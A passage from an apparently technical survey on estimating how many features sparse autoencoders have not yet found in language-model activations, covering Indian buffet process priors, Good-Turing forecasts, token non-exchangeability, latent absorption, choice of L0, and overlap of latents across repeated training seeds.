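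Elvira, Chainais and Dobigeon (2017), in *Bayesian nonparametric Principal Component Analysis*, required the directions to be perpendicular, which limits their number to the dimension of the data. Their sampler proposes new directions where the unexplained variation is greatest. It accepts a proposal with a probability that depends on the improvement in fit, the prior, and a correction for how it chose the proposal. They also inferred α instead of fixing it. They tested the method on simulated data with 4 true directions in 16 dimensions, 5 in 25, and 6 in 36. The most probable number of directions was correct with at least 100 rows of data in the first case, about 500 in the second and about 1,000 in the third.

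These components were much stronger than the noise. In another test, all 16 dimensions contained a real component, but only two had a larger variance than the noise. The sampler found two components with 200 rows and also with 2,000. The inferred number of features is therefore at best the number strong enough to stand out from the noise, and a feature that is both rare and weak is unlikely to be counted.

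The number of components was less clear on real images. Elvira and colleagues applied the model to 200 handwritten sixes and sevens with 572 pixels each. About 70% of the sampled values lay in two separate ranges, from 3 to 18 components and from 83 to 130. The model still sorted the digits with an error rate of about 1.5%, so success at such a task is weak evidence that the number of components is right.

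Perpendicular directions also rule out superposition, so these results may not carry over to language models.

### Spurious columns when the mass is fixed

Elvira and colleagues proved that more data does not remove the extra columns if α is fixed. Adding a column with a single 1 to any incidence matrix divides the prior probability by at most a constant times N and worsens the fit by at most a constant factor. But the 1 can go in any of N rows, so the two factors of N cancel, and matrices with one column too many keep a fixed share of the posterior probability however large N becomes. The posterior probability of the true number of columns therefore never approaches 1. The argument applies to any IBP model in which adding such a column worsens the fit by at most a constant factor.

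They also proved that if the data are pure Gaussian noise with known variance, the probability of the correct answer, zero features, falls to zero as N grows.

*The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) reports a similar effect in simulations with four true features and a fixed mass. The rows of the incidence matrix were measured variables instead of samples. As their number rose from 50 to 300, the IBP overestimated the number of features by a growing margin. Ohn's alternative, which gave accurate estimates throughout, is a beta-Bernoulli model with a Poisson prior on the total, so its expected number of features levels off. But its prior settings gave features an average prevalence of 10/21, or about 48%, and such settings would be a poor choice for finding features that occur once in a million tokens.

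Inferring α seems to solve the problem in simulations by Elvira and colleagues, though they have no proof. If the true number of features stays at 4, the estimate of α after N rows is about 4 divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which shrinks as N grows. After 1,000 rows the estimate is about 0.53, and the IBP forecasts 0.37 new features in the next 1,000 rows. There are no new features to find, so the forecast is slightly too high, but the error is harmless.

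### When the model itself is wrong

So far the data have come from the same model that the researcher fits. Real activations may have non-Gaussian noise, and a property may not correspond to a single direction. Extra columns can then improve the fit by compensating for these mismatches.

More data makes this worse. Suppose an unnecessary column raises the log-likelihood by 0.001 per row, and the penalties for adding it come to 20. With 1,000 rows the total gain is 1, so the column isn't worth adding. With 100,000 rows the gain is 100, so the model includes it. The model adds columns to correct even smaller errors as the data grow.

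*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) examines mixture models, in which each observation belongs to one group. It proves that if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the probability of any particular finite number of groups tends to zero as data accumulate. If the researcher sets a maximum, the estimate typically ends up there. The proof does not cover models in which an observation can have several features.

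The evidence for those models comes mostly from tests of other ways to choose the number of components. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analysed an image of a city that recorded light intensity at 162 wavelengths for each pixel. The reference analysis had five materials. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra components, chose seven. A more cautious method, which compares the data with randomly shuffled versions, chose three.

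They also simulated mutation counts from breast cancers, and the criterion chose the largest number they allowed even when the model was correct. This test therefore does not isolate the effect of a wrong model. *Model selection and robust inference of mutational signatures* (2022) gives a clearer case, in which existing methods greatly overestimated the number of underlying processes when mutation counts varied more than the assumed noise allowed.

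Li and colleagues propose a correction that tolerates a set amount of misfit in each component. It adds up only the misfit beyond that tolerance and selects the smallest number of components that minimizes the total. It selected five materials for the city image. But the researcher has to set the tolerance, either from similar data with known answers or by looking for a number of components that remains best over a range of tolerances. Li and colleagues suspect that no fully general rule exists. For a language model, researchers have no comparable data in which they know every feature.

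Growth in the number of features is therefore hard to interpret. *Streaming Inference for Infinite Feature Models* (Schaeffer, Du and colleagues, 2022) shows that principal component analysis needs more components to explain a set of handwritten characters as the set grows. The discovery curve could look the same whether the new characters contain new features or the extra components compensate for a model that does not suit handwriting.

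### Applying the model to a language model

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have placed an IBP or beta process prior on a language model's activations. *Continual Learning using a Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary of Weight Factors* (2020) applies an IBP to the factors that make up a neural network's weights rather than to its activations, and in practice it caps the number of factors.

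*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) comes closer by deriving a sparse autoencoder from an explicit prior. Each topic contributes a Poisson number of times, each time with a random strength. Finding the best set of active topics exactly would require searching all their combinations, so the paper replaces the prior with a fixed number of active topics. The researcher chooses this number.

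*Priors in Time* criticizes sparse autoencoders for assuming that the number of concepts needed to explain the activations stays roughly constant through a text. An IBP prior would also make this assumption, because it gives every row the same average number of features. The assumption is wrong if concepts accumulate as a text goes on.

The time and memory required are another obstacle. With a billion tokens and a million features, one sweep of a simple Gibbs sampler involves 10¹⁵ decisions. At a billion decisions per second, a sweep would take about 12 days, and the 1,000 sweeps that Griffiths and Ghahramani ran for their 100 small images would take about 32 years. Their version also needs a matrix with a row and a column for every feature, which would contain 10¹² numbers.

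A sparse autoencoder's encoder also compares every token with every direction, but it can process thousands of tokens in parallel, and training typically uses each token only once. The sampler has to make many of its updates in sequence, because each depends on the others, and it must store the incidence matrix between sweeps.

Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the computation needed with a recursive form of the IBP that processes rows as they arrive. Its average running time grows only slightly faster than the number of rows, and its average memory use grows logarithmically. On synthetic and real data, it matched or beat five other inference methods in less time. The logarithmic growth in memory matches the growth in the number of features when σ is 0. Under a power law, the number of features to store would grow much faster.

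### Training first and counting afterwards

Researchers can use less computation by first training a sparse autoencoder in the usual way, then recording which latents fire in each row and fitting the IBP to that table as if they had observed it directly. The fit needs only N and the number of rows in which each latent fired. For a dictionary with a million latents, that means a million counts, which researchers can collect in a single pass through the text.

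The two-step approach also keeps the columns fixed as the number of rows, N, grows, whereas a joint model can add columns to compensate for its own errors.

The second step treats one dictionary as certain, even though another might explain the activations equally well with different features and a different number of singletons. A joint sampler produces many plausible tables, and a researcher could make a forecast from each and pool the results.

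Pooling forecasts from several dictionaries can widen the interval considerably. Suppose one dictionary gives a Poisson forecast of 1,000 new features, with a 95% interval of about 938 to 1,062. If the forecasts from equally plausible dictionaries have a standard deviation of 150, the pooled interval is about 700 to 1,300. Pooling does not correct errors that all the dictionaries share, such as a wrong assumption about the noise.

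## Tokens and documents as samples

In an incidence matrix built from a trained dictionary, the rows are tokens or documents and the columns are latents. The simplest rule enters a 1 wherever a latent's value is above zero. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use this rule for vision models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, deliberately ignoring how strongly each latent fires. A basic IBP fitted to this matrix assumes that the rows are exchangeable, that latents fire independently, and that a latent fires whenever its feature is present. Measurements of real dictionaries contradict all three assumptions, though some violations do little harm to a forecast.

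### The ceiling set by a fixed dictionary

For a fixed dictionary, the unseen-feature count is the number of latents that have not yet fired but will fire in the next M rows. The total of seen and unseen features can therefore never exceed F. The count also excludes features that have no latent, such as the London boroughs missing from Templeton and colleagues' dictionary.

An IBP has no such ceiling. For example, a TopK dictionary might have F = 16,384 latents, of which k = 64 fire on each token. An IBP with α = 64, c = 1 and σ = 0.5 gives the right number of latents per token, but its expected number of distinct latents reaches 16,384 after about 13,000 tokens and about 144,000 after a million, nearly nine times the dictionary's size.

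A beta-Bernoulli model with J set to F avoids this error. If K latents have fired, F − K have not, and the researcher needs to estimate only how many of those will fire in the next M rows. Some of the remaining latents may be dead, meaning they never fire on any text, so F can be far above the number that will ever fire.

The count also depends on the rule that decides which latents fire. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) introduces a rule called Feature Choice, under which each latent fires on a set number of tokens in every batch, the ones that match it best. Every latent therefore fires in the first batch, and the unseen-feature count is zero from then on, no matter how many of the network's features the dictionary lacks.

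A forecast for a fixed dictionary is still useful to an auditor who labels latents by reading the texts on which they fire. The auditor can't label a latent that has never fired, but can use the forecast to estimate how many more would fire for the first time in another million tokens.

### Why tokens are not exchangeable

If tokens were exchangeable, a token would resemble its neighbours no more than it resembles tokens from another book, and the fifth token of a text would have the same statistics as the five-hundredth.

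*Priors in Time* tested this on the activations of two language models run on samples of the Pile, a large public collection of text. At each position, it estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension across many texts, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. This number rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change along the text. The correlation between a token's activations and those of earlier tokens also depended on position. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations.

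*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a test that applies directly to latents. The test calculates how often a latent fires in both of two adjacent chunks of a document, then subtracts how often the latent fires in both of two chunks of similar length from different documents. If chunks were exchangeable, the difference would average zero. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds persistence into the autoencoder by learning how long each latent's activity tends to last.

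Repetition within documents can make a forecast very inaccurate. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents for rare topics, and each fires in one document in 1,000, on exactly 50 tokens of that document. After 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, about 632 of these latents have fired and 368 have not. Another 1,000 documents should add about 232 new ones.

With tokens as rows, each of the 632 latents has fired at least 50 times. None has appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimator predicts no new latents in the next token. The Good-Toulmin series subtracts every latent seen an even number of times, which here is all 632, so it predicts minus 632 new latents in the next million tokens. With documents as rows, about 368 latents have appeared once, 184 twice and 61 three times, and the same series correctly predicts about 232 new latents.

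The remedy is to sample whole documents. Eriksson similarly treats each day of collecting butterflies as a sample, because members of a species tend to gather in the same places, which makes separate days more plausibly independent than separate specimens. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses documents as the unit for finding correlations, counting two features as occurring together if both appear anywhere in the same document.

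Documents are exchangeable if the researcher picks them at random from one collection, but not if the first N come from an encyclopedia and the next M are computer code. A researcher who only split the encyclopedia at random would not notice how the code differs, as with the two cancer databases.

The documents should also be similar in length, because an IBP allows little variation in the number of features per row. A researcher could take the first 512 tokens of each document. The forecast would then cover only those positions, and the rise in intrinsic dimension suggests that longer texts might activate other latents. The same caution applies to training on short passages, such as the 64-token passages Ayonrinde used to train autoencoders.

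### Latents that fire together

Latents within a row are still dependent when the rows are documents. In *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) found that latents occur together more often than expected by chance, even in large dictionaries. Some groups of latents together cover a small subject, such as the days of the week or positions in a web address. *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke's summary of this work on the language model GPT-2 Small, reports that such clusters become smaller and less common as dictionaries get wider.

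*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* measures the effect for each pair of latents by dividing the number of times the two fire near each other by the number expected from their separate frequencies. Independent latents would have a ratio of about 1. For each latent, it then picks the eight others with the highest ratios as partners.

A high ratio can have different causes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, latents jointly represent one curved shape in activation space, as several latents might divide up a circle of weekdays. In the second, latents represent separate concepts that often appear in the same texts. The paper also notes that latents which fire almost everywhere co-occur with everything. In practice, some latents fire on between 10% and 50% of tokens.

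TopK adds a weak dependence in the opposite direction. Only k latents can fire on a token, so each one that fires makes the others less likely to fire. If all 16,384 latents were equally common, the correlation between any two would be −1/16,383, which is negligible. But the number of latents firing on each token would always be 64, while under an IBP with α = 64 it would usually range from about 48 to 80.

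As with tumour mutations, dependence within rows doesn't change the expected unseen-feature count for given prevalences, but it increases the error. Suppose 6,400 latents each have a prevalence of 1/N, and M = N. Each has a 23% chance of being absent from the first N rows and present in the next N, so about 1,488 new latents should appear on average. If the latents fire independently, the standard deviation of this count is about 34. If they fire in groups of 64 that always fire together, the expected count is the same, but the standard deviation is about 270.

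Dependence between rows is more harmful than dependence within them. In the rare-topics example, repeated firings made the forecast wrong, while grouped latents only make it less certain. Using documents instead of tokens as rows moves much of the dependence from between rows to within them.

### How large the error could be

When each row is a single token, a TopK dictionary has bounded arity with B = k. With k = 64 and M = N, Eriksson's bound on the mean squared error of the Good-Toulmin forecast becomes

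127 × E[K] + E[U].

The latents seen in the first N rows and the new ones in the next N total at most F = 16,384. The bound is therefore at most 127 × 16,384, or about 2.08 million, and the typical error is at most the square root of that, about 1,440 latents.

Eriksson's other version of the bound uses the number of rows instead of the number of latents. For a million tokens, it allows a mean squared error of 2 × 64² × 1,000,000, or a typical error of about 90,500 latents. That is more than five times the width of the dictionary, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

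Another inequality in the same paper gives a tighter limit on the error when the dictionary is fixed. When M = N, the part of the mean squared error due to dependence is at most the expected number of ordered pairs of latents that fire for the first time in the same row. Each latent can share its first row with at most 63 others, so there are at most 63F such pairs. The rest of the mean squared error is at most F, so the total is at most 64F, and the typical error is at most √(64 × 16,384) = 1,024 latents. Without dependence, the limit would be √16,384 = 128 latents.

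The limit of 1,024 is useful only while many latents have yet to fire. Once a researcher has seen more than 14,336 latents fire, fewer than 2,048 remain, and guessing that half of those will fire can't be wrong by more than 1,024.

The actual error is probably much smaller than the limit. When M = N, a pair of latents adds less than e^(−2D) to the mean squared error, where D is the expected number of the first N rows in which exactly one of the two fires. If D is 3, the pair adds less than 0.0025. Common latents that merely co-occur more often than chance therefore add almost nothing. Dependence adds appreciable error only among rare latents and among latents that rarely fire without each other.

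Other activation rules weaken the guarantee. BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest values across a batch, can give one token more than k latents and another fewer. JumpReLU sets no limit below F on the number of latents a token can activate.

Eriksson's bounds also require independent rows, so the rows can't be a million consecutive tokens. A researcher could instead take one random token from each of a million documents. This keeps B at 64 but takes a lot of computation, because the language model has to process the text before each chosen token. Combining several tokens from each document into one row wastes less computation but increases B. The table shows the resulting limits for F = 16,384 and M = N.

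| One row | Most latents a row could contain, B | Limit on the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token from a document | 64 | 1,024 |
| 16 tokens from a document | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 1,000 tokens from a document | 16,384 | 16,384 |

The last limit is useless, since any forecast between 0 and F is at least that accurate. Real documents would contain fewer latents than the maximum, but even if none contained more than 3,000, the limit would be about 7,000. Documents are closer to exchangeable than tokens when used as rows, but TopK doesn't provide the guarantee for them that it does for tokens.

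Researchers can instead measure the error directly by drawing 40 separate sets of N documents, using 20 of them to forecast how many new latents appear in the other 20, and comparing the forecasts with the actual counts. Text is plentiful enough for this, whereas geneticists who study rare cancers have too few patients.

### When a latent stays silent

As a record of latents, the table contains no detection errors, because each latent either fires or does not. Errors arise when a latent does not fire and researchers take this as evidence that its feature is absent.

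*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this goes wrong. A latent for words that begin with S might not activate on the word "short", because a latent for "short" already supplies that information. Klotz and colleagues define absorption as a general feature developing blind spots that specialized latents cover.

The training objective encourages absorption. Suppose "mathematics" and "algebra" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and algebra never appears without mathematics. With one latent for each, a text about algebra needs two active latents whose values add up to 2. A single latent that points in the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with a value of √2, or about 1.41. This reduces the penalty on the sum of the values and, in a TopK dictionary, frees one of the k places. The mathematics latent then fires only on other kinds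 of mathematics. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the general condition that no latent in an optimal dictionary turns on only while another is active, which rules out the two-latent arrangement.

The model of imperfect detection that Masoero and colleagues used for sequencing machines gives every variant the same chance φ of detection at each appearance. It does not describe absorption well, because absorption affects only some latents and hides the same cases every time.

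Absorption usually makes little difference to the count for a common feature, because the feature's general latent soon fires on a case that no specialized latent covers. But absorption can make a common feature look rare. Suppose a feature is present in 1% of tokens and specialized latents cover 999 of every 1,000 appearances. The general latent then fires on one token in 100,000. After 10,000 tokens, the feature has appeared about 100 times, but there is about a 90% chance that the general latent has never fired. An auditor who relied on a general latent for deception could miss any kind of deception that had its own latent.

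Firing patterns also depend on the text. Dorrell found that real dictionaries satisfied the optimality conditions on their training data but increasingly violated them on less similar data. A forecast from one collection of text may therefore not apply to another, even with the same dictionary.

### Setting the number of active latents

Another source of error is a poorly chosen L0, the average number of latents active on a token, which is k in a TopK dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from five known features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started a second dictionary at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution,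 and the latents for the four other features each absorbed part of the shared feature's direction.

This happened because a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the activations better than the correct one when L0 is too low. In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were present. With an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0, and every latent in the trained dictionary mixed features. When L0 was too high, at 18, the trained dictionary also mixed features, but many of its latents were correct.

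Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The dictionaries were best at detecting known concepts when L0 was around 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, and the k = 64 in the example above may well be too low. Raising k to 200 would increase the limit on the typical error from 1,024 to about 1,810 latents.

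They suggest choosing L0 without labelled concepts by measuring the average alignment between pairs of the dictionary's directions. Mixed latents share components, so their directions are more alike. In the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the true L0. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so they recommend it mainly for recognizing L0 values that are clearly too low.

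If latents are mixtures of features, a column records several features at once. A feature can then appear for the first time without any new latent firing, and the number of latents no longer corresponds to the number of features.

Even a well-chosen k is wrong for some tokens. Ayonrinde points out that TopK gives every token the same number of latents, although some tokens are harder to reconstruct than others. With k = 64, a token with only 20 features could activate 64 latents, 44 of them spurious. If a spurious latent had never fired before, it would enter the table as a false singleton and inflate the forecast.

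### How often latents fire

An IBP with σ above 0 assumes that the prevalences of rare features follow a power law. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this for three TopK dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2b. The smallest had 16,384 latents and k = 64. Peter and Søgaard counted how often each latent fired over 100,000 tokens and ranked the latents from most to least frequent. In the middle of the ranking, frequency was roughly proportional to 1/rank^a, with a between 1.00 and 1.20.

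This corresponds to a σ of 1/a, or between 0.83 and 1. An IBP requires σ below 1, because otherwise the average number of features per row would be infinite. The measured slope therefore implies that the number of features grows almost as fast as the model allows.

The rarest latents fired much less often than the power law predicts. Ayonrinde found the same in public dictionaries from Gao and colleagues. A curve proportional to 1/(rank + 6.8) described the frequencies well overall, but the latents ranked beyond about 20,000 fell below it. Ayonrinde suggests that training causes this, because a latent that seldom fires gets few updates, which makes it less useful, so it fires even less.

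The latents below the curve largely determine the forecast. If the curve held exactly for all 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, the rarest latent would fire about once in 2,000 tokens. If tokens were also independent, only about 15 latents would still be silent after 10,000 tokens, and practically none after 100,000. The power law would not describe any latents that remained silent after that.

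Some theoretical work assumes a power law throughout. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial data for testing autoencoders, uses one by default because concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) also bases its theory on a power law. These assumptions are about the features in a network, but the measurements are of latents, whose frequencies also depend on training. Ayonrinde, for example, adds a training term that helps latents that have fallen well below the fitted curve, so a better fit to the power law partly reflects the researcher's choice to include that term.

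The ceiling can make the share of singletons, Q₁/K, a misleading estimate of σ. Under the exact curve, this share would be about 0.72 after 100 tokens, 0.41 after 1,000 and 0.005 after 10,000. It keeps falling instead of settling at a fixed value because the silent latents run out.

After 1,000 tokens, about 11,100 latents would have fired and 5,300 would not. About 2,900 more should fire for the first time in the next 1,000 tokens. The Good-Toulmin series gives this number on average, while the power-law formula gives about 3,700. For the 9,000 tokens after the first 1,000, the power-law formula predicts about 17,600 new latents, more than three times the 5,300 that remain in the dictionary.

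## Repeated training runs as samples

A fixed dictionary limits the number of columns. That limit disappears when each row is a training run with its own random seed and each column is a distinct direction. Each row has about F ones, but the number of columns can keep growing because a new run can learn directions that no earlier run learned.

Runs are also much closer to exchangeable than tokens are. If researchers draw the seeds independently and keep everything else the same, the order of the runs carries no information. The columns are harder to define, because latent number 500 in one run does not correspond to latent number 500 in another.

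### Deciding when two latents match

Researchers compare latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Matches by chance are practically impossible, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. But the threshold is loose, because when two directions have a cosine of 0.7, projecting one onto the other preserves only 49% of its squared length.

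If each latent simply took its nearest neighbour, several latents could claim the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose run A has latents A1 and A2, and run B has B1 and B2:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing A1 with B1, the closest two, leaves A2 to pair with B2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6. Both of these pairs pass the threshold, so neither run has a singleton.

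Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires. They called a latent shared if both runs paired it with the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. They called all other latents orphans. The similarities fell into a high group and a low group. Pairing latents by nearest neighbour instead hardly changed the share of matches.

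With more than two runs, it can be unclear whether three latents belong in one column or two. If latent A matches B and B matches C, each with a cosine of 0.7, A and C can still be perpendicular. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, build a pool of distinct directions by going through the latents of all runs in turn and adding each one whose cosine with everything already in the pool is below 0.7. This gives a definite number of columns, but the number can depend on the order of the runs.

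Latents with similar directions may still affect the model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent from a vision model's activations, separately removed its Hungarian partner, a latent from another run, and compared how the model's output changed. The removals counted as equivalent if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. These pairs included both weak and strong matches. A simple rule predicted which pairs would pass with at most 3.4% errors, but it required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. If researchers defined a column by its effect on the model, they would therefore find fewer matches and more singletons than with the 0.7 threshold.

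### Keeping the runs independent

Two runs that start from the same random weights share more directions than two independent runs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this with dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Pythia-70M, a small language model. After 200 million training activations, runs from different seeds shared 19.8% of their directions at a cosine above 0.9, while runs with the same starting weights but different data orders shared 30.0%.

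Shared starting weights can mislead anyone who uses published dictionaries as samples. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of archetypal sparse autoencoders to shared starting weights.

Dead latents cause a different error. Their directions are unlikely to match any in another run, so they would enter the table as false singletons. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) screens out collapsed latents by requiring a cosine above 0.1 between each latent's encoder and decoder directions.

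### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for wider dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B.

Capture-recapture is the simplest way to estimate a total from an overlap. A biologist marks n₁ fish, returns them to a lake, and later catches n₂ fish, of which m are marked. If all fish are equally easy to catch, the share of marked fish in the second catch should equal the share in the lake, so the lake contains about n₁n₂/m fish. For the Pythia runs, the formula gives 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 directions. For Llama 3 8B, it gives 131,072/0.30, or about 437,000.

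More runs show that the Pythia estimate of 78,000 directions is far too low. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries, and on average about 35% of a run's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. That is about 11,500 latents per run, or 103,000 singletons in all, which already exceeds the estimated total. The other 192,000 latents represent between 21,000 directions, if each appeared in all nine runs, and 96,000, if each appeared in only two. The nine runs therefore contain between 125,000 and 199,000 distinct directions.

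Capture-recapture fails here because some directions are much easier to find than others. If every direction had a 42% chance of appearing in each run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) of a run's latents would be missing from all eight other runs.

An IBP allows prevalences to vary. Its formula for new features implies that the share of run N's latents that appear in none of the other N − 1 runs is, on average, (c + σ)_(N−1)/(c + 1)_(N−1). Setting this share to 58% for two runs and 35% for nine gives σ ≈ 0.76 and c ≈ −0.42. The table compares this fit with three alternatives. The percentages come from Paulo and Belrose, who did not fit any of these models.

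| Model | Found in only one of two runs | Found in only one of nine runs | New latents in a tenth run | Total directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prevalences | 58% | 1% | 240 | 78,000 |
| IBP, σ = 0, c = 1.38 | 58% | 15% | 4,400 | unlimited |
| IBP, σ = 0.76, c = −0.42 | 58% | 35% | 11,100 | unlimited |
| Two groups of directions | 58% | 35% | 10,700 | 306,000 |

No beta-Bernoulli model fits both percentages, because any that gives 58% for two runs gives between 1% and 15% for nine. But the total could still be finite. In the last row's model, there are about 12,300 directions that every run finds and 293,000 others that each have a 7% chance of being found in any given run. This model fits the data as well as the IBP does and gives almost the same forecast for a tenth run.

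The forecast of about 11,000 new latents is therefore fairly reliable. The Good-Turing estimator, which needs no prior, gives a similar figure of 103,000/9, or about 11,500. Estimates of the total are highly unreliable, since two models that fit equally well give 306,000 and infinity.

Forecasts much further ahead are also uncertain. Under the fitted IBP, 100 runs would contain about 830,000 distinct directions, and the hundredth run would still add about 6,200. The share of orphans would keep falling towards zero, but halving it from 35% would take about 140 runs. Paulo and Belrose found that a power law fitted their curve significantly better with a constant added. The constant means that some share of every run's latents would never reappear, however many runs were trained. An IBP with σ below 1 does not allow this, because the share must tend to zero.

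Suppose the offset is 25%, an invented value. A power law with that offset passing through 58% and 35% predicts about 11,200 new latents in the tenth run, almost the same as the IBP. In the thousandth run it predicts about 8,300, compared with 3,500 for the IBP. Nine runs are too few to show which curve is right.

Dependence between directions adds further uncertainty, and Eriksson's bound is too loose to help much, because a single row contains 32,768 directions. For nine further runs, the fitted IBP predicts about 92,000 new directions, and the bound on the typical error is about 97,000.

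### Reappearance over 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the prevalences more directly. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, changing only the seed. They chose one run as an anchor and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's decoder direction. This rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, which also requires the encoder directions to agree.

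On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to that average. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

An IBP can produce this pattern. A direction with prevalence θ appears in the anchor run with probability θ, so multiplying the rate measure by θ gives the distribution for the anchor's latents. This is a beta distribution with parameters 1 − σ and c + σ, which is concentrated near both 0 and 1 when both parameters are below 1. With σ = 0.63 and c = −0.50, the predicted share of latents with a reappearance rate of 5% or less is 9%, the share with a rate of 95% or more is 53%, and the average rate is 74%. The measured values were 9.8%, 52.2% and about 75%.

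The unstable group is small in any one run, but it represents far more directions than the stable group. A direction with a prevalence of 5% appears in one run in 20, so for each such direction in the anchor there are about 19 others that the anchor missed. The anchor's 8,600 or so stable latents represent roughly 8,600 directions, while its 1,600 unstable latents represent at least 32,000. If the unstable ones typically appeared in one run in 1,000, they would represent 1.6 million. Even 96 runs are too few to distinguish a prevalence of one in 1,000 from one in a million, so they don't determine the total.

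With these fitted parameters, the IBP formula gives a pool of about 39,000 distinct directions after 10 runs and about 126,000 after 96, and the next run would add about 740. These figures are calculated from the fit, not counted from the pool.

Finding the common directions takes far fewer runs. Ten runs have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a direction with a prevalence of 50%. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries of 16,384 latents from the most frequently recurring directions in their pool, and stable directions dominated with only a modest number of source runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A researcher who wants only the reproducible directions therefore does not need hundreds of runs.

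### Training length and settings

All these numbers depend on how long each dictionary trains. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rose with training time, and three papers from late 2026 show that the effect can be strong.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on part of the data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using the same rule for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data, so a dictionary can score well on the usual measures while most of its directions would still change with more data.

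Li found that the overlap between seeds in the Pythia-70M dictionaries also rose with training, reaching 19.8% after 200 million activations. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an S-shaped rise for k = 64 and k = 128. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none were stable at k = 256.

Longer training may not remove the instability entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. If that plateau is real, it resembles the constant offset in Paulo and Belrose's curve.

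The type of autoencoder matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
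| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

Since each unstable latent represents at least 20 directions, the ReLU dictionary implies at least 1,000 rare directions and the TopK dictionary with k = 80 implies at least 39,000, although the network is the same. The estimates describe what each training procedure can find, so a forecast from TopK runs is of little use for estimating how many directions ReLU runs have missed.

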